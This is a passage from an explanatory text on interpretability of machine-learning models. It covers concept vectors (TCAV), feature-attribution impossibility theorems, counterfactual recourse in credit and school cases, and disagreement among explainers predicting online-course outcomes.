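To compare TCAV with heatmaps, Kim and colleagues needed a case in which they knew what the network relied on. They printed a word at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions. In one version every caption named the object, and in the others they replaced a fixed share of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify the pictures by the object, the caption or both.

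They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions would do badly on these, while one that relied on the objects would do as well as before. For cabs, all the networks depended mainly on the object, even the one whose training captions had always been right. For cucumbers, the networks depended more on the object when more of the training captions were wrong. The TCAV scores for "object" and "caption" followed this pattern closely for both classes.

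The lay viewers saw only heatmaps. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They used two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. They also used two kinds of heatmap, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Each participant did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of class and heatmap type. In each task, participants looked at four photographs with their heatmaps. They then rated how important the object and the caption each were to the model, from 1 to 10, and how confident they were, on a five-point scale.

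Participants using the heatmaps correctly judged whether the object or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would have given 50. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For cabs, participants who saw heatmaps of the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more, although the object did. Comparing the two kinds of heatmap would not have helped, because they never both conveyed the right answer.

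When reading the heatmaps, participants were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

The experiment is stronger evidence against heatmaps than for TCAV, because the participants never saw the concept scores. Kim and colleagues compared those scores with the truth themselves. A sentence such as "the object mattered more than the caption" is probably easier to read correctly than a heatmap, but a lay person might well mistake a score of 0.6 for a probability or a share of the decision.

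### Three weaknesses of concept vectors

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines what a concept vector represents, using ordinary photographs and Elements, a collection of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. In Elements, the researchers decide which of these properties determine the class. They identified three ways a concept vector can mislead.

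A concept vector belongs to one layer, and different layers can give different answers about the concept's influence. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between them is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of the concept vector. This is unlikely in a trained network. In one of their networks, the influence of the concept "cross" on the class "solid red squares" was positive when measured in one layer and negative in the next. Such contradictions were a minority. On a scale from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all layers agree on the direction), average agreement was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for photographs. But for 23 per cent of concept-class pairs in the artificial pictures, and 14 per cent in the photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed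 with the rest.

Concepts can also be entangled, so that a vector with one label partly represents something else. In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle. Nicolson and colleagues tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant, but red still received a high score. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not depend on red. The vector labelled "red" pointed partly towards triangles, so its score was accurate but its label was wrong. The nurse's vector would have the same problem, because pupils who were ill for months also missed a lot of school. A high score for "long illness" might only mean that the network counts absences, whatever their cause.

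Finally, a vector can depend on position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. A user can make such vectors on purpose to test whether a network takes position into account. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often could not be distinguished from random vectors. The scores correctly indicated that this network used position.

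### Checks, and a skin-cancer network that did not pass them

Nicolson and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up concept vectors. They recommend a check for each weakness:

- Compute the vector and its score in several layers, and draw no conclusion if the layers disagree.
- Measure the angles between the vectors of related concepts. Concepts that exclude each other should point apart, and a high score for one concept may be due to another that points the same way.
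- Map how strong the vector is at each position in the image, and compare the map with where the concept ought to matter.

These checks supplement the linear classifier's accuracy and the significance test. To show how useful the checks are, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The scores looked encouraging at first, because irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

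But with random pictures as the comparison set, the classifiers behind these vectors were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the researchers compared each concept with lesions that lacked the feature. The vector for regular blood vessels also pointed away from, or at right angles to, every other concept's vector except the one for irregular blood vessels, its opposite. This is probably because those two vectors came from the same comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the medical concepts could not be interpreted. The explanation was plausible, but there was no good evidence that it was faithful, and a dermatologist who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

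They also tested for a ruler in the photograph, which would be a spurious feature that the model should not use. The test at one layer suggested that a ruler made a malignant result more likely, and the test at another suggested the opposite. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, so there was no basis for preferring either.

### Scores that change from one run to the next

Pupil D in the table illustrates a general problem. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, with the same network and concept, because the random examples differ. They prove that using ten times as many random examples reduces the variance of the vector to about a tenth. But the variance of the score often stops falling, because some inputs have a sensitivity of almost exactly zero, and even a very small movement of the vector changes its sign. They advise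 dividing the random examples among several runs of moderate size and averaging the scores. Experiments on photographs, text and a table of adult incomes supported this.

Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the examples among runs, because each run then has fewer examples and produces a noisier vector. They use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. Each input contributes Φ(S/τ), where τ is how much S typically varies with the choice of examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.1 for all five pupils, then A and B each contribute almost 1, C contributes 0.79, D 0.5 and E 0.08. These average to a score of 0.67. Turning the vector by one degree now raises the score only to 0.69.

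Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, one version of this score has the same average as the score from several runs and a variance that is no larger, so their advice is better where those assumptions hold. The version in the example, which divides by τ, can be read as the probability that the concept has a positive influence, but it doesn't measure the size of that influence. With enough examples, a concept that hardly matters but always pushes in the same direction would score close to 1.

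A more serious criticism concerns the significance test. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) tried TCAV on concepts that should be unrelated to the class, using colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". Every one of these concepts was significant under the t-test. None was significant under the paper's proposed alternative, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples many times and checks whether the real vector scores higher than the vectors from the shuffled sets. The experiment used only two classes, and we cannot be certain that a network ignores a shark's texture, but these limitations can hardly account for a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent. The result also casts some doubt on the findings about aprons and ping-pong balls, which relied on the t-test as a safeguard too.

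### What a user can conclude

A TCAV score describes a whole class, so the nurse's 0.6 applies to the pupils who failed as a group and may not hold for each of them. For pupil E, a move towards "long illness" would lower the risk score, so a letter to her parents that cited the 0.6 would be wrong about her.

The software also computes a value of S for each pupil, which could be sent instead, but a test by Pfau and colleagues suggests that such individual values can be unreliable. They trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which the cancerous samples had extra contrast, so that it would learn to rely on contrast. Then they changed the contrast of each image by 3 per cent and measured how much the prediction changed. TCAV's values for single images had no relation to these changes (the rank correlation was −0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Their own variant, which had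 a correlation of 0.85, moves the activations a finite distance along the vector and reruns the rest of the network, so it takes account of curves in the network's response. On pictures of clothing the advantage was smaller, and the variant put 64 per cent of pairs of images in the right order, compared with 53 per cent for TCAV.

A concept also gets no score unless someone thinks to test it. Kim and colleagues knew to test captions because they had printed them. An auditor examining someone else's network might test stripes, colours and shapes, find nothing wrong, and miss the captions. Likewise, parents could not learn from a low score for "neighbourhood" whether the network uses a concept such as "has an older brother who was expelled". A heatmap has an advantage here because it can highlight something the viewer did not have in mind, although the caption experiment suggests that lay viewers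 will often misread it.

### Concepts that software finds

Some methods try to remove this limit by looking for the concepts automatically. *FastCAV* (2025) describes one of them, ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which cuts the pictures of a class into segments, groups similar segments, discards the unsuitable groups and ranks the rest by their TCAV scores. A person then only has to look at each group and name it. The ranking still depends on concept vectors, so it has the same weaknesses. In the thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), Nicolson makes concept vectors from written phrases, without any example pictures. Testing a concept then takes much less work, though someone still has to supply the phrases.

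Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A network can represent more features than a layer has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept that people can recognise. A person or a language model then names each direction from the pictures that activate it most.

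Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the usual quality measures for image autoencoders indicate that the directions the autoencoders learn are interpretable. They added their own measure, in which a language model reads captions of image patches that activate a direction, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to predict the activations for other patches. The description is scored by how close the predictions are. None of the usual measures correlated with this one, or with each other. A supplier who cites a good score on one of these measures has therefore not shown that people can understand the directions.

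Several research groups have tested whether people can understand the concepts. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field looked at pictures for each feature from a sparse autoencoder and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Other studies gave participants tasks instead of asking only for their opinion. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 users find the one picture in a set that did not belong to the concept, and name concepts in one or two words or write "no pattern". *ConEx* (2026) included user studies with 58 participants, in which one task was to describe concepts in their own words. The researchers then calculated how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were, and how much they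 differed from descriptions of other concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a similar odd-one-out test for passages of text with 42 online workers, and had another 24 try to predict the model's output. Some user studies involve no lay people. The 12 participants who evaluated *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features in language models, were computer science students who had already taken part in research on these models.

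Odd-one-out and naming tests measure whether people see the same thing in a group of pictures. This agreement is necessary if an explanation is to use the concept's name, but it does not show that the network uses the concept. A group of snowy backgrounds would pass easily, even if the network's output did not depend on snow.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, argue that this gap is hard to close after training. The network does not compute its output from the concepts that a post-hoc method extracts, so their importance can only be estimated. They instead build a sparse autoencoder into the network, so that the output depends only on the concepts and their contributions add up exactly to the score. In one picture, for example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". Users found these concepts more interpretable than those of earlier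 methods. However, the provider has to replace its existing model, as it would to adopt a model that grades essays through the concepts of a rubric.

Even then, people may not benefit. Nicolson's thesis includes a study of sonographers who estimated fetal age with help from a model whose explanations were comparisons with typical images. The explanations could reduce the sonographers' trust and accuracy when the model's reasoning did not match their own.

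## Whether an attribution says what to change

A mother who reads "practice: +0.64" in a letter from the school will probably conclude that more practice would raise her daughter's score. If the letter listed practice as zero, she would conclude that practice made no difference. Both conclusions can be wrong, even if the software calculated the attributions correctly.

Suppose the school has a second model, which estimates a pupil's chance of passing a maths exam from a single feature: the hours she spends on practice exercises. Call this h, scaled from 0 to 1. The model is

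F(h) = 4h(1 − h)

The estimate rises from 0 at h = 0 to 1 at h = 0.5, then falls to 0 at h = 1. A network could learn this pattern if the pupils who practise most are mainly those who find maths hard.

With no practice as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes all of F(h) − F(0) to h, the only feature. For a girl at h = 0.8, this attribution is +0.64. But the slope there, 4 − 8h, is −2.4, so an extra hundredth of practice would lower her estimate by about 2.4 percentage points. A classmate at h = 1 gets an attribution of 0, although the slope there is −4. A hundredth less practice would raise his estimate by about 4 percentage points.

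Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 0.8, and the steep climb at the start outweighs the decline at the end. The attribution of 0.64 correctly compares the girl with a pupil who does no practice, but her mother wanted a comparison with a girl who practises a little more than she does.

### Why no reading rule can fix this

A careful reader might hope to find a better rule, perhaps one that also considers the size of the attribution or the choice of baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that there is no reliable one for any method that is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. (One of them, Been Kim, also led the work on TCAV.)

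Let G(h) = 0.8h be a second model. At h = 0.8, G also gives an estimate of 0.64 and, with the same baseline, an attribution of 0.64 to practice. But more practice lowers the estimate under F and raises it under G. The mother sees the same score and attribution under either model, so however skilled she is at reading them, she cannot tell which model the school has, or whether more practice would raise the estimate.

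To state the theorem, take a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether more practice would lower the estimate. A reading rule takes the attribution and answers "yes" with some probability. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "yes" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when that is true. In the trial with eye doctors these were shares of patients. Here they are worst cases, the lowest values over all the models that the school might have. The theorem is that

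specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin that comes up "yes" 70 per cent of the time, regardless of the model, does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof uses pairs like F and G. The rule receives the same attribution for both, so it must output "yes" with the same probability, p. The correct output is "yes" for F and "no" for G, so the sensitivity can be at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p. Their sum therefore cannot exceed 1.

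The proof needs such a pair to exist for every question the reader might ask, which requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain curves that bend where the proof needs them to. Piecewise linear curves are enough, and ReLU networks produce them easily. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the question is about. If the question is about h between 0.7 and 0.9, the curve can take any shape between 0 and 0.7, so two models can behave differently within the range and still end up the same height above the baseline. For models with many features, the proof uses sums of one curve per feature. Linearity lets the proof treat each curve separately, and completeness ties the attribution to the curve's height above the baseline.

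### Trained networks and the limits of the theorem

Curves like F are a worst case, and training might rarely produce them, in which case the natural reading would usually be right. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on networks trained on tables and images. One task was recourse, which means finding a change a person can make to get a better result. For this, the reader must infer whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The other task was detecting spurious features, for which the reader must infer whether the output depends on a feature at all.

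On these tasks integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing, which makes it hard to dismiss F as a purely theoretical example. The comparison also included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete and so fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues published the results only as curves of sensitivity against false alarms, without summary statistics, so it is hard to judge how large the differences between methods are.

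The theorem does not cover some cases, such as linear models. There, dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the feature's weight, and so the effect of any change to that feature. The attribution alone can still mislead. If a pupil practises less than average and the baseline is an average pupil, practice gets a negative attribution even in a model where more practice always helps. A reader who knows the baseline can correct for this, unless the feature's distance from it is zero.

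The gradient also works for very small changes. At h = 0.8 the slope is −2.4, which predicts an estimate of 0.88 at h = 0.7, and the true value is 0.84. The gradient fails for larger changes. At h = 0.1 the slope is 3.2, which predicts an estimate of 2.92 at h = 0.9, but a probability can't exceed 1.

### What later work made of it

One response is to give up one of the two properties. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the theorem as making a trade-off explicit and describes choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It specifies attributions for very simple functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and builds the attributions of other models from these. The theorem does not apply to methods that lack one of the properties,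 but they can still mislead. The plain gradient, for example, is linear but not complete. At the top of F, where h = 0.5, it is zero even though any sizeable change in h would lower the estimate.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define when an explanation is informative. They imagine someone who knows only that the model belongs to a certain class. Once she sees the output for one pupil, she can rule out the models in that class that would have given a different output. Seeing the explanation lets her also rule out those that would have explained the output differently. They call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining set of models less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

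By this definition, an explanation that repeats the score is uninformative, even though it is faithful. An explanation that the provider invents without looking at the model is also uninformative. The gradient is highly informative if the model is known to be linear, because the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. It is uninformative if the function may have tiny, steep wiggles, because the gradient may then reflect only a wiggle. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and that SHAP values are uninformative for the class of all decision trees. SHAP values become informative when the trees are shallow.

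The class of all differentiable functions is extremely large, and a supplier could fairly object that its network is nothing like the worst of them. The result is useful in practice because the supplier then has to say how its network differs. If the supplier guaranteed that the slope of F never changes by more than 8 per unit of h, the slope at h = 0.8 would be enough to show that the estimate at h = 0.7 lies between 0.84 and 0.92. Günther and colleagues propose disclosures of this kind, or explanations that the provider certifies for a whole region around the person's record. Their theorem on gradients does not directly cover integrated gradients, which uses gradients from elsewhere on the path, so the two impossibility results complement each other.

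Another objection is that a feature can help a model predict an outcome without being statistically associated with that outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give importance to such features, called suppressor variables. Suppose a pupil's recorded absences include days when the school bus broke down. Breakdowns have nothing to do with failing the year, but a model that subtracts them gets a better measure of the absences that matter. An attribution to breakdowns is faithful because the model uses them, but a family would be wrong to infer that breakdowns protect children from failing.

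### Running the model again

In the preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define exactly what they want to know. The software can then often find the answer by changing the input and running the model again, a much simpler approach than a new attribution method. For the girl at h = 0.8, two more runs are enough to distinguish F from G.

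| Model | h = 0.7 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.9 | Attribution at h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| G | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The same approach would tell apart the two models that gave identical attributions to the student with a score of 0.40. (The European court judgment discussed later also mentions varying a person's data.)

Querying a model repeatedly takes computing time. If each feature required 2,000 runs of the model, ten features would require 20,000, which a small network for tabular data can do in seconds. At 2,000 runs each, the 30,000 colour values of a small photograph would require 60 million. People also rarely want to know what changing a single pixel would do. Someone has to decide which changes to try, and the provider has to run them or let others run them, since parents have no access to the model.

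Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, applied the idea to credit. Lenders in the United States must give people the main reasons for a refusal, and they commonly choose those reasons with SHAP or LIME. Cheon and colleagues trained logistic regressions and two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost, on three public data sets about borrowers. None of these models is a deep network. For each refused applicant, they identified the changes the person could make to each feature, ran the model on the changed records, and checked whether changing any one of the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores could reverse the refusal.

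For the logistic regression on a data set of 5,842 people, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of the LIME explanations contained no feature whose change alone would have led to approval. Only 41.0 per cent of the refused applicants could have obtained approval by changing one feature. Another 36.8 per cent would have had to change several at once, and for 22.2 per cent no possible change would have helped. Even a perfect method would therefore have found no such feature for 59 per cent of the applicants. Where such a feature existed, SHAP included one for slightly more than half of the applicants and LIME for fewer than one in five.

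A logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, so the curves behind the impossibility theorem cannot be the cause. An attribution doesn't show what a person can change or how far she is from the threshold. Age, for example, may contribute a great deal to a refusal, but an applicant cannot change it. Removing the unchangeable features from the list helped on all three data sets, though on this one 70.3 per cent of SHAP's explanations still contained nothing useful.

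The tree-based models had the further problem that F illustrates. One applicant, who was using 99 per cent of her available credit, would have been approved at 66 per cent but refused at 55. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have obtained the loan only if his income had fallen by at least 581. A letter that listed "credit use" and "income" would have correctly named the factors that affected the decisions, but following the obvious advice would have failed.

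Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score, the share of the possible changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0. An explanation built from these scores includes only features that can help. The lender also learns which refusals no single change could reverse, and can then check whether a combination of changes would. The lender would still have to tell the applicant that reducing his loans to one would not get him approved.

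### Counterfactual explanations as a direct answer

A counterfactual explanation gives that missing detail, because it names the changed values. The usual definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that much research still uses it unchanged. For a person with features x and an unfavourable decision M(x) = 0, the counterfactual is the closest input with a favourable one:

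xᶜ = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = 1

where d is a measure of distance. Suppose the school offers an advanced course to pupils whose estimate is at least 0.75. F reaches that value at h = 0.25, stays above it until h = 0.75 and then drops below it again. The girl at h = 0.8 would therefore learn that she would have got a place at h = 0.75. Her mother now knows that the model would have preferred slightly less practice, which is the opposite of what she would have concluded from the attribution.

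This is a fact about the model, and acting on it could be a mistake. If long hours are a sign that a pupil finds maths hard, cutting them would improve the girl's estimate but might reduce her real chance of passing. The applicant who needed a lower income is in a similar position.

How much the mother can infer also depends on how the software searches. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the closest one. She could then be sure that no change smaller than 0.05 would have been enough. In practice, the software usually searches nearby and returns some point with a different decision, which they call a weak counterfactual. If it returned h = 0.7, she would know that the girl would have got a place at that value, but she could not rule out that 0.79 would also have worked.

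Every value from 0.25 to 0.75 is correct in the sense that it would have changed the decision. With several features, the choice is even wider. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that there may be infinitely many counterfactuals for one case and uses a cost function, which assigns a cost to each change, to choose among them. As with the baseline in integrated gradients, the explanation depends on the cost function, and the data do not determine it. A school that assigns the same cost to ten fewer absences and ten fewer late assignments has made an assumption about the family's life. A girl who looks after a sick parent in the mornings may find it far easier to hand in homework on time than to miss less school.

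Two nearly identical people can also receive opposite advice. The applicant who was using 99 per cent of her credit would have been approved below 50.4 per cent or between 65.1 and 67.7 per cent. If she had been using 57 per cent, the nearest approval would have required her to use less credit, but at 58 per cent it would have required her to use more. An explanation that always gives the direction of the nearest approval must therefore reverse somewhere between those two figures. A smoother explanation would look more consistent, but near the reversal it would have to be wrong or give no direction.

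### Changes that people can make

The closest counterfactual may require a different age or birthplace, or a combination of values that no real pupil has. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) therefore separates several requirements. A counterfactual is feasible if it leaves fixed features alone, changes others only in possible directions and respects the causal links between them. It counts as recourse if the changes are also small and few. Plausibility is a further advantage. The paper uses the term more narrowly than the rest of the field, to mean that the changed record resembles those of people who really got the favourable outcome.

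Causal links between inputs are easy to overlook. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of income, which affects savings, and points out that a counterfactual describes a different state without specifying how to reach it. The student with a risk score of a·m has a = 0.8 for absences and m = 0.5 for missed assignments. If the school sends letters only above 0.25 and her missed assignments stayed the same, she would have to reduce her absences by 0.30 to reach the threshold. But a pupil who is in class more often probably also hands in more work. If every reduction in a brings half as large a reduction in m, she needs to reduce her absences by only about 0.19. The ordinary counterfactual overstates the necessary reduction by more than half, and she might have concluded from it that the goal was out of reach.

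For this reason, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift from finding the nearest counterfactual to finding the easiest set of actions that would have the desired effect. Finding those actions requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. A school's supplier is unlikely to have one and could not obtain it from the prediction model alone. An approximate causal model may be better than none, but the family would then depend on two models and have an explanation of only one.

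According to the same paper, studies generally find that people consider counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable result. But counterfactuals that do not fit a person's needs may be worse than such lists. People also benefited more from being able to rule out or limit certain changes than from ranking features by priority. The girl who looks after her parent, for example, may find it hard to rank ten features but knows that she cannot come in earlier. The provider often has no record of such circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) cites work in which counterfactuals had little advantage over simple reason codes when users had attributes unknown to the system.

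Even good recourse helps only people who accept the decision the model is used to make. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that recourse usually begins after someone else has fixed the target, such as admission or credit. A counterfactual can help the girl get a place in the advanced course. But if her mother thinks that hours of practice should not affect who gets one, a list of ways to meet the model's criteria does not address her objection, and she needs someone at the school with the authority to change the criterion.

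## Predicting who will pass an online course

An online course collects far more data about its students than the school in the earlier examples does. The platform logs every quiz answer and every time someone plays, pauses or rewinds a video. Many people who enrol never finish, so the organisers want to know who is likely to fail while there is still time to help. Researchers often use a recurrent network for this because the order of events matters. The network processes the data week by week, carries forward a summary of earlier weeks, and outputs the probability that the student will pass.

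Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, trained deep networks to predict who would pass five open online courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They started with the logs of 75,992 students from 2013 to 2015. Many of these students had dropped out early, and a logistic regression, which is a readable model, could identify them from their assignment grades in the first two weeks. It gave about three-quarters of the students a probability of failing above 99 per cent, and removing them left 19,805.

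For the remaining students, software turned the clicks into 42 features per week, including how regularly a student studied, how many sessions they had, what share of the videos they replayed and whether they tried quizzes ahead of schedule. A ten-week course therefore had 420 inputs per student. The networks' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy for students who passed and their accuracy for students who failed, was above 90 per cent in every course. These networks had the logs of the whole course, so the figure does not measure how well they would work as an early warning.

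### Five explainers, the same students

The researchers explained the predictions for 100 students in each course, half of whom had passed. They chose the students so that the sample included confident correct predictions, confident wrong ones, and uncertain ones. Explaining every prediction would have taken too long because the counterfactual methods needed 30 minutes per student.

The researchers used LIME, two versions of SHAP that estimate the same values in different ways, and two methods related to counterfactuals. DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) searches for several different changes that would reverse the prediction. CEM (the contrastive explanation method), as they used it, looks for what must stay absent from a student's record for the prediction to remain the same. They converted the results to importance scores between 0 and 1, without plus or minus signs, and compared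 the scores and rankings for each student.

For a course on digital signal processing, the five explainers' top-five lists contained 13 different features. Full agreement would have given 5, and no overlap would have given 25. LIME gave weight only to features from the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to features from the first week. The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, as they should, and DiCE's results were close to theirs. CEM's results were not, although CEM, like DiCE, is a counterfactual method.

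When Swamy and colleagues plotted the results for all five courses together, the points clustered by explainer rather than by course. An explainer's results for a course on African cities were more like its results for a course on microcontrollers than like another explainer's results for African cities. This is troubling because an explanation should depend mainly on the model and the students.

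Some of the disagreement may come from settings. In a follow-up study, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023), LIME again highlighted very few features, and the researchers traced this to a default that limits it to ten. They also found differences in direction, which a default cannot easily explain. In two mathematics and engineering courses, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student attempted as a sign of failing, while LIME treated it as neutral or a sign of passing. LIME also gave starting quizzes early a positive weight, while SHAP gave it a negative one.

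### One student, two correct rankings

An invented example shows how two explainers can conflict without either making a mistake. A student has watched a tenth of the videos and attempted four-tenths of the quizzes, so v = 0.1 and q = 0.4. The model is

f = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − q)

which means that either activity can partly make up for a lack of the other. The student's score is 0.46, and the model predicts a pass from 0.5. A typical student has v = 0.5 and q = 0.4, and a score of 0.70.

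| Explanation (invented figures) | Videos | Quizzes | What the student would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with the typical student | −0.24 | 0 | Catch up on videos and leave the quizzes alone |
| LIME, from small changes to the record | 0.6 | 0.9 | Do more quizzes first |

SHAP attributes the whole gap of 0.24 to videos because the student differs from the typical one only in videos. This correctly explains why the score is below average. LIME estimates how steeply the score rises near the student's own record, where it rises faster with quizzes. Running the model again confirms this. Another tenth of the quizzes would raise the score to 0.55, and another tenth of the videos would raise it to 0.52. A student with one free evening would therefore do better to spend it on quizzes, if both take equally long.

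A different reference point can reverse the ranking, as a different baseline can in integrated gradients. When the reference point is a student who has done nothing, SHAP assigns 0.38 to quizzes and 0.08 to videos.

Correlated features are another problem in real logs, since students who watch many videos usually attempt many quizzes too. KernelSHAP, one of the two SHAP versions in the study, replaces some features with random values from other students. This can create records that hardly ever occur, such as hundreds of clicks in a single short session, and the network's output for them still affects the explanation. LIME makes smaller changes and so tests different records. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, point out that correlation can distort SHAP values and lead a counterfactual to recommend changing a stand-in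 for the feature that matters. For example, if two homework marks are almost always the same, an attribution may divide the credit between them while a counterfactual names only one.

### Is agreement a good sign?

An explanation can seem more trustworthy when several methods produce it. Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, tested whether methods agree more when the network is more accurate. They trained small networks on data from two groups of students, 269 users of an e-learning system and 132 people taking a first programming course in Brazil. They saved copies of each network during training, explained every copy's predictions with nine methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, and measured how closely the methods' top features matched in identity, sign and rank.

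As the networks became more accurate, the explanations agreed more. For the programming course, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement was above 0.8 in 87.5 per cent of the comparisons, and for the other group in 79 per cent. Silva and colleagues advise against explaining a network whose AUC is below 0.8. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who passed above one who failed.)

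This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. All the copies for one group come from a single training run, so the effect of accuracy can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changes during training. The test sets were also tiny, with about 20 and 40 students. Nor does high accuracy guarantee that explainers agree, since the explainers for the EPFL networks diverged even though those networks were above 90 per cent accuracy. However, the EPFL networks had far more inputs.

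Agreement between methods doesn't establish that their explanations are faithful to the network either. Six of the nine methods use the network's gradients, so they share part of their calculation and may make the same errors. The practice model from the previous section is an extreme case because it has only one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients must agree about it, and both would mislead the girl's mother. Disagreement is equally weak evidence of a fault, as shown by the student whose two different rankings were both correct.

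Swamy and colleagues tried to check the explanations against the curriculum instead. In the signal processing course, week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. They trained networks to predict whether a student's assignment mark in week 5 or week 9 would be above average, then checked whether LIME, SHAP and CEM gave weight to the earlier weeks. All three partly did so for week 5. For week 9, LIME did not show the connection and the other two showed only traces of it. But as the researchers acknowledge, the networks may not have used the earlier weeks at all. A match with the curriculum therefore makes an explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful, and an explanation that doesn't match could still be a faithful account of a network that relies mainly on recent behaviour.

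### What educators made of the explanations

For the follow-up study, Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university teachers of science and technology subjects, using the first five interviews to refine the questions. Each of the other 21 considered two related courses. They chose the features they expected to separate students who passed from those who failed. Then they saw three unnamed explanations and said which they trusted most. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. The third was a control that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by taking a counterfactual method's results and switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing.

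The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of teachers:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, with classes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| All courses | 17 | 13 | 12 |

Random choices would have given each explanation about 14 votes, so these experts were hardly better than chance at avoiding the wrong one. Only three of the 21 picked the same method for both courses. This is less damning than it looks, because the researchers shuffled the labels, so the teachers could not know which method they had chosen before. They were judging two charts, and a method may well produce a better chart for one course than for another.

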